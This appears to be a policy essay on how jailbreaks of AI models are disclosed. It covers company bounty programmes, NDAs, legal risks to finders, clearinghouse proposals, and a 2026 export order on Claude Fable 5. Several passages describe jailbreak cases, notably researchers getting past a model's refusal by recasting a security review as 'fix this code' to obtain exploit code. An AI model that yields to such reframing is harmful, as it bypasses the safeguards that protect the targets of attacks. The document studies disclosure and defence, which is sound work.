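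When a paper doesn't include code, defenders have to rebuild the attack before they can test their own systems. They usually have other work to do, and attackers may be able to spend more time on the rebuilding. Published code also lets other researchers check whether an attack works as well as its inventors say.

These arguments for publishing in full apply almost as strongly if the company gets a few weeks' notice first. The better argument for skipping notice is that some companies ignore private reports or accept them only from people who sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that some people who find jailbreaks post them to force a quick fix, as Bugtraq's supporters hoped to force software makers to fix their products.

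Zou and colleagues thought their code would add little harm "for the time being", since many jailbreaks were already public, but they expected the risks to grow as AI systems began to act autonomously. Models in 2026 can carry out long hacking tasks by themselves, so someone releasing a universal jailbreak today cannot simply rely on the reasoning of 2023.

### How long public jailbreaks keep working

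A developer can block a prompt quickly, but the technique behind it may last much longer. OpenAI had blocked the original extraction instruction in ChatGPT by the time journalists tried it, yet Dropbox still had a working variant in January 2024. According to Gülen, Pliny's jailbreak of the open-weight models used the same basic approach that had worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the approach lasted more than a year.

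In a broader test by MLCommons, eleven known attacks raised the share of unsafe answers across eight systems from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automated judges tended to count some safe answers as unsafe, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

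Old techniques seem to do worse against the best classifiers. Davies and colleagues knew of no earlier automated attack, including the one Zou and colleagues released, that had produced a universal jailbreak for dangerous biology questions on the protected Claude and GPT-5 models. But the simple public techniques Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention still work on some leading models, so how long a public technique stays useful depends heavily on the model being attacked. None of these tests tracked a fixed set of published prompts over time, so they can't be used to estimate a typical lifetime.

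### Use by criminals and armed groups

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members to jailbreak AI models to get help repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

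These second-hand summaries are worth taking seriously, but they are weak evidence about publication because they do not establish whether the groups copied public jailbreaks or wrote their own, or how much uplift the groups got. A group could also turn to an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, though probably a less capable one.

Still, a group that is teaching its members to jailbreak could use a ready-made prompt the same day, but it would need much more skill to use a paper like the one by Davies and colleagues. This is a good reason to withhold working prompts for dangerous requests, even while there is little evidence of misuse.

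## Reporting a jailbreak to an AI company

Suppose the researcher in the opening case decides to give the companies a chance to fix their models before posting the prompt. The prompt works on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and gets answers about biological weapons, chemical weapons and breaking into computer networks. Each company has its own rules for reporting a jailbreak, and some have no real procedure. With a flaw in five companies' software, the researcher could send each of them the same report with the same 90-day deadline.

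### OpenAI

OpenAI pays the most for a biological jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a bounty for one model into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* gives the terms of the earlier bounty, which suggest what the test involves. A single prompt had to get answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering its moderation, and only the first person to manage this earned the full $25,000. Success with chemistry or hacking questions didn't count.

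Finders whom OpenAI turns away have few other options at the company. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty that anyone can enter, but the program excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers AI agents that an outsider can hijack, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and that it can fix in specific steps. A universal jailbreak might qualify, but the finder would have to submit it to know. Quinn, on the news site Digit, puts the top reward at $7,500.

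Ordinary security flaws get much clearer treatment. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the finder to stay silent while it works on a fix, and then agrees on a timetable for publication. This policy excludes jailbreaks too. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes new rates from November under which an exceptional security finding can earn more than three times the biological reward. But the base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT is normally up to $30,000, so OpenAI doesn't consistently pay less for jailbreaks.

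### Anthropic

Anthropic has a similar private bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. The company said it limited the programme to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. It moved them to a successor programme that May and continued to accept applications.

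In mid-2026 Anthropic added a very different programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Finders can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, although it has warned that people might be tempted to sell jailbreaks to criminals if there aren't enough well-paid ways to report them.

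The same prompt can therefore fall under different rules at the same company. A finder who submits it with answers about hacking can eventually publish the method, but one who submits it to the weapons bounty may have to keep it secret forever.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. The US government had just restricted access to Fable 5 because of an alleged hacking jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed a credible way to handle such reports. The timing supports their explanation, but there is also a reasonable case for treating the two subjects differently. Software makers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while nobody can protect people from a new pathogen in the same way. That justifies keeping the model's answers about weapons secret for longer, though it is a weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak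 existed.

Anthropic also has routes for people who are not in either programme. Its public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its May 2026 terms give an email address for reporting them. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* list another address, and in 2025 it introduced a web form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, which *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak directly. However, an address only helps if someone answers, as the team that reported the cipher-based attack found.

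### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google pays up to $30,000 for security flaws in its AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, though Google encourages people to report them by other means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those means, which let a user either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe or fill in a form explaining why it breaks the law in their country. Neither has a place to describe the method, so Google would have to work it out from the answers the jailbreak produced. The thumbs-down brings no acknowledgement, and the legal form warns that Google may take no action.

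Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no concrete way to report one to the company. SpaceXAI's bounty terms give a safety email address for reports about its models. Barton-Cooper reported the chemical weapon jailbreak to that address and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's record of its model's dangers might later help injured people prove negligence. That gives companies a real incentive to stay silent, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced SpaceXAI, and outsiders can't tell deliberate silence from an unread inbox. Ignoring a report also isn't obviously safer for the company, because the finder still has the email and could show a court that the company was warned and did nothing.

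| Route | Who can use it | Top reward | Can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, weapons jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $25,000 in 2025 | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |
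| Google, feedback in the product | Any user | None | No NDA | No NDA |
| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Anyone | None | No NDA | No NDA |
| Meta | No concrete route | None | No NDA | No NDA |

Each company also decides for itself how serious a jailbreak is, usually by criteria the finder cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say one developer may give its top rating to a jailbreak that another barely notices. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, yet even FAR.AI finds that they dispute its ratings and set their own timetables for repairs. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, so a finder can at least estimate the score before the company reviews the report.

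A finder can also get paid by entering a contest. The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaks of leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Before entering, the finder would need to know whether the organisers will pass the method to all five companies.

### Silence after the fix

OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. Both companies therefore ask researchers to withhold their findings, while under their policies for ordinary security flaws they ask researchers only to delay publication.

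In their security policies, OpenAI asks for silence until a fix protects its users, and Anthropic asks to coordinate publication so that nobody is harmed in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that once a company has fixed a jailbreak, the agreements protect its reputation more than they protect the public.

Some dangers remain after a fix. A small variation of the prompt might get past the repaired safeguards, as happened with ChatGPT's training data, and the answers about weapons stay dangerous even if the model would no longer give them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's compromise deals with both dangers because it would keep the full prompts and answers secret. It would also let finders notify governments and any other company whose models have the same weakness.

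That last change matters most for the finder in this example. A prompt that OpenAI has blocked may still work on the other four companies' models, so the finder has as much reason to tell those companies as to avoid publishing it. It isn't clear that the bounty agreements allow the finder to tell them. A finder who wants to warn all five companies should probably do it before signing, since sending the same emails under an NDA might be a breach of contract.

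A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can also bind people who gain nothing from it. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work suited their interests but the NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

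Anthropic's terms are more open but also have a gap. In its security bounty, the company says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It refers them to HackerOne's general guidelines and sets no deadline of its own for giving that permission. If Anthropic's new 30-day deadline is fair to volunteers who maintain free software, Anthropic, with its resources, should be able to accept a deadline too.

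### Why companies leave jailbreaks out of ordinary bounties

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded jailbreaks. The programme's page, as quoted by TechTarget, explained that problems with a model's answers "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google gives much the same reason, saying that these problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

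Some jailbreaks are easier to block than others. No single patch could stop the automated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026, but OpenAI blocked the original instruction for extracting ChatGPT's training data. A company has to read the report to find out which kind of jailbreak it has. A bounty doesn't have to depend on whether the flaw is easy to repair, because the finder has done useful work either way.

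Companies have also shown that bounties for jailbreaks can work. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reports that the company offered up to $15,000 for serious jailbreaks. Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic executive, said many earlier programmes had excluded them. Anthropic then held a public contest with eight levels of questions about dangerous subjects. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another came close with a nearly universal one, and two needed several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne ran the contest and sells such services, so its praise for the event is weak evidence, but the results show that a company can define a serious jailbreak well enough to pay for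 it.

The volume of trivial reports is a better reason for caution. If every chatbot user could claim a reward for making the model swear, staff would have little time for jailbreaks that help people build weapons. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. That rule would filter out most trivial reports without excluding universal jailbreaks.

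### What the finder risks by reporting

The most likely penalty is losing an account. A company can close it for breaking the terms of use, which ends the research and may also take away a tool the finder needs for work. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies could read common bans on "reverse engineering" and automatic data collection broadly enough to cover tests of a model. In principle, a company could also sue for breach of contract.

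Criminal liability in the United States looks less likely, at least for someone who types prompts into their own account. The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it harder to treat misuse of permitted access as a crime. The finder would have a weaker defense if they opened a second account after a ban, because they had been told to stay out. The Justice Department has promised not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks, because it is about security flaws and companies routinely classify jailbreaks as content problems.

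A company might also argue that a jailbreak breaches US copyright law, specifically the DMCA, by getting past a digital lock. In 2024 supporters of AI research asked for an exemption for people who test models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The office accepted that the research was important but concluded that an exemption would not remove the obstacles researchers had described, such as closed accounts and restrictive terms of use, because these came from the companies' control over their own services.

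This reasoning should reassure the finder a little, since it implies that contracts are usually the bigger obstacle. But the office did not rule out that a jailbreak could count as getting past a digital lock, so a lawyer could still threaten to sue over one. Felten's team withdrew its paper in 2001 after such a threat. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

None of the ten state AI bills reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) gives researchers a safe harbor. The bills, from seven states, require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents, and some require audits. They create no offences or liability for researchers. By August 2026, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review focuses mainly on people who use a model to test other systems. Disclose.io worries that developers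 with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from honest security specialists, though it labels this an inference. Connecticut's law makes such refusals less likely by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation. None of the provisions described in the review would prevent a ban or lawsuit against someone who tests the model itself.

### Safe harbors and standard reports

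Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's published testing rules. Anthropic's security bounty already has a safe harbor, but it applies when researchers have made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination", so a researcher who disagreed with the company could not rely on it. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks, so it is doubtful that the safe harbor covers them.

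A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it, so someone testing five companies' chatbots would need five of them, and a prosecutor could still ignore them all. Safe harbors would still remove the most immediate threats, especially if they covered account closures as well as lawsuits.

The second part of the proposal is a standard report that would identify the model, the time of the test, the policy that the output violates and the steps for reproducing the flaw. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the report would also include how often the harmful output appeared. An engineer at Google could then tell whether a prompt that worked nine times in ten on OpenAI's model worked at all on Google's. Longpre and Appel also want companies to let finders report anonymously and still answer questions during the repair, which is hard to do over plain email. Anonymity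 would help someone who fears a ban, though a company could often identify the account by searching its logs for the prompt.

### Transluce's two rules

A research organisation can set its own deadline instead of waiting for companies to agree on one. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which took effect in August 2026, the AI testing nonprofit Transluce generally warns developers about a security vulnerability and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only by agreement with a developer that is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models are likely to share the flaw.

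Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, along with severe weaknesses in the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. For behavioral flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. The decision depends partly on whether the company is likely to fix the flaw in time and whether secrecy would make the public safer. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child, for example, benefit from learning at once that it encourages self-harm, while an attacker learns almost nothing useful. Publishing a prompt that gets a model to answer weapons questions, however, would help attackers more than it would help the public.

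Some universal jailbreaks fall between the two rules, because Transluce defines a security vulnerability as one that has a specific, feasible technical fix, and these jailbreaks have none. The policy's exceptions let Transluce withhold details that would mainly benefit criminals, especially when nobody can repair the model. A finder could likewise publish at 60 days that the jailbreak exists and what kind of weakness it exploits, but leave out the prompt.

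Transluce may also refuse to give advance notice to companies that offer no reasonable safe harbor or that have retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, but users could suffer if a company learns about a dangerous flaw from the news. Transluce would do better to use this exception for behavioral flaws than for universal jailbreaks. The policy allows NDAs, which Transluce may have to sign to get special access to a model, so its 60-day limit is most reliable when it tests models that anyone can use.

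### Telling every affected company

AI companies have one way to share jailbreaks with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. Someone who finds a jailbreak could therefore report it to one member and hope that company warns the others. But the finder can't check whether it does, and the agreement doesn't help companies outside the forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members actually share.

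They would prefer an independent clearinghouse that took reports on every company's models. The finder's report would go through these stages:

1. The clearinghouse checks the finder's identity and accepts the report under a limited confidentiality agreement.
2. Its staff grade the jailbreak on a scale that all the companies have helped to write, and outside experts check whether the answers about weapons are really dangerous.
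3. It notifies all five companies and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and sets an embargo.
4. The companies share what they learn about blocking the jailbreak.
5. When the embargo ends, the finder gets public credit and a reward paid for by the companies, and can describe the work.

The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. Customers could then compare companies without seeing the prompts. Longpre and Appel proposed a similar centre that would cover a wider range of flaws and also notify companies that supply data or build products on someone else's model.

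This would solve the finder's main problem, having to negotiate with five companies separately, but it would also create new risks. A collection of working weapons jailbreaks would be a very attractive target for spies and criminals. The PHP embargo of 2026 leaked from a group of nearly 100 software vendors. Far fewer companies make leading AI models, but government agencies would add to the number of people who know about each jailbreak. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by giving agencies a description of the jailbreak and its severity instead of the prompt. Funding from the companies might also tempt the clearinghouse's staff to understate how severe jailbreaks are, so the outside experts would need the power to overrule them.

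Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, so a finder could use it without waiting for a new institution. But CERT/CC cannot make a company answer. When a software maker ignores it, CERT/CC can publish the flaw so that customers can protect themselves. Members of the public cannot protect themselves in the same way from someone else's use of a weapons jailbreak, so if an AI company did not reply by the deadline, the next step would have to be a public warning that leaves out the working prompt.

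## The export order on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the White House heard about it. Three days after the model's release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it off worldwide. Unlike most government measures against cryptographers, the order restricted the model and left everyone free to publish the jailbreak. But it gave people who find jailbreaks a new reason not to disclose them.

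### Eighteen days

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and security |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
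| June 30 | The department withdraws the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers all tried to break Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic saying the government had approved the launch. Anthropic's public statement on the day of the order mentioned the government's tests but not an approval.

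How the report reached officials is only partly known. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it in a call with the White House, but that it is unclear why Amazon was testing the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem before the government stepped in. CNAS says several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

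Anthropic received the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown took longer, and Willison (2026), a programmer who ran a script to check the connection, had access until 9:59 pm.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of June 26, which lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. More than 100 American institutions regained access, according to a Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s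 Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Returning the more dangerous version first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it, since they could vet 100 institutions but not the general public.

### How a bar on foreigners shut out Americans

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those working for Anthropic and, under the deemed export rule, those in the United States. In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

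Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship to obey the order and still serve Americans. An internet address may suggest which country a user is in, but not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets the department require a company, by letter, to get a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

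Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in this argument. Anthropic's users received only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be needed if the department already had that power.

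The order's geographic scope was also unusual. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to users in Canada and China. The best justification is probably that someone in Canada can forward a model's answers to China or lend an account to someone there, though the same reasoning would apply to almost any online service. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds, but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

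On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

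Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that letters of this kind did not require such a review. He denied that the order rested on a phone call and said it came from an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible, since a model with strong safeguards may still be too risky to release, but Kessler's answer did not make clear what evidence had persuaded the department.

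Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The suit was still pending when the department withdrew the controls, which probably left the court little to decide. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules ended without a final ruling for a similar reason.

### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not explain why this risk justified the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials described the source of the jailbreak report as a "highly credible trusted partner" and complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

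The fear was reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a jailbreak completely removed Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with an account could use those abilities. Officials who had just heard that a major technology company had got past the safeguards might well have wanted to stop the model first and investigate afterwards.

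Bad relations between Anthropic and the government may also have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said an "attitude fix" by Anthropic might be enough to resolve the dispute. This anonymous remark is weak evidence of why Lutnick signed the order, but it does not suggest that officials had a technical standard the company could meet.

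### What Amazon's researchers had done

Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She wrote for Luta Security that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked the models to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

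Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. A programmer has to find a flaw to repair it, and a script that triggers the flaw shows whether the repair worked. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in someone else's code. Both are right, so the dispute was over whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything that other tools did not.

Anthropic tested this and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

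These results are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little or no uplift, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved on harder targets. This is because the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and weaker models can find many flaws of that kind. To rule out a serious jailbreak, someone would need to test the technique on difficult code containing flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic may have done this during its two weeks of work with the government, but its public account does not describe such a test.

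Anthropic's account also changed a little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, described the finding as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company did not mention the exploit code until its account of June 30, which called the whole episode routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block put developing exploits in the second most dangerous category. The code that Amazon obtained was probably harmless, but it was closer to what the safeguards were meant to stop than Anthropic's description implies. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's concern centred on the model's ability to write demonstrations of a flaw.

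### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 80 security specialists had signed it by June 14 and nearly 150 within a few days, including people from Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signatories argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that defenders would lose a valuable tool while Chinese models kept improving.

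Moussouris wrote that the other signers had not read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore useful evidence of what competing models could do, which many of them knew from daily work, but it cannot confirm her reading of the paper. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and no reviewer picked by the government or Amazon has publicly described the paper.

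Moussouris's involvement may have made matters worse for Anthropic. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and resented the company for consulting her. She also sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If a government treats an outside review as a hostile act, companies will be less willing to ask for one, and the public will have to rely on the company's word or the government's.

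### The repair and its cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, and right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure, so customers could see how well the fix worked but not how often it raised false alarms. CyberScoop expected the classifier to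 make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

The repair also did little to stop attackers from finding the same flaws, because they could use other models, including Opus 4.8, which now handles the blocked requests. For the narrow problem in Amazon's report, the main effect was probably to satisfy the government. A stricter classifier might also stop more dangerous versions of the technique, but Anthropic published no measurements of that.

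Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards before release, supply staff and computing power to help, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. Lutnick announced that the two sides had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No law requires the government to approve a model before release, but Anthropic had just lost its main product for 18 days and had little reason to object to the word "approve".

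### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the crisis on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

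An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results with severe consequences.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or types of attack the same technique works on. If it works on only one flaw, the score is 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
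- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique in the first place.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessor can raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that found the flaw while it was still unknown would have scored high for capability gain. If the jailbreak worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored 0 for breadth, and the total might have understated the danger of giving attackers an unknown flaw in widely used software. The assessor could then have raised the level. If the model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be 0 and the result CJS-0, because the flaw is now known.

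By this method, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0. It would score high on the last two axes, since the key request was three ordinary words and Moussouris had published them. But if Haiku 4.5 could produce the same results, the jailbreak added no capability and the other scores would not count. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's position in the dispute, and Anthropic drafted it while the dispute was going on, which is a reason to involve others in setting the rules. Uplift is still a sensible measure, since blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere protects almost nobody.

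But measuring a jailbreak against other available models can understate the danger. If three companies' models all help with the same dangerous task, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, and each company can cite the other two in its defense. Each jailbreak would rate as minor on the scale even if the combined danger were large. Regulators would need a separate way to decide what no public model should do.

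The discoverability score is also odd because it can fall to 0 when a trusted reporter stays silent, even if someone else could easily find the technique. This rewards finders for staying silent but ignores rediscovery, which is most likely for the techniques that are easiest to find.

### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It too has four axes, and they overlap with Anthropic's.

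| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it last through a long conversation or an autonomous task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

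Depth is a useful addition. A jailbreak that works for only one answer may not help with a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, but one that keeps working while the model acts by itself could let the model carry out much of the attack. Anthropic's scale captures some of this under breadth, because a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step, but an assessor could easily miss the difference. Anthropic's draft gives clearer rules for combining the scores, which CNAS does not attempt, but it covers only hacking, while CNAS's axes also apply to biological and chemical weapons.

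The bigger difference is who would do the rating. Anthropic offered its scale as a shared way for companies and governments to discuss jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk, from a patch to cutting off public access. If this process had existed in June, officials would have tested Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 before deciding what to do about Fable 5.

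CNAS would also have this process "authorize public disclosure". That is unobjectionable if it only means deciding when the government itself releases information. But if people who find attacks had to wait for permission to publish them, the requirement would be a prior restraint, and courts would probably require the deadlines and judicial review that the encryption rules lacked.

### Was GPT-5.6 held to the same standard?

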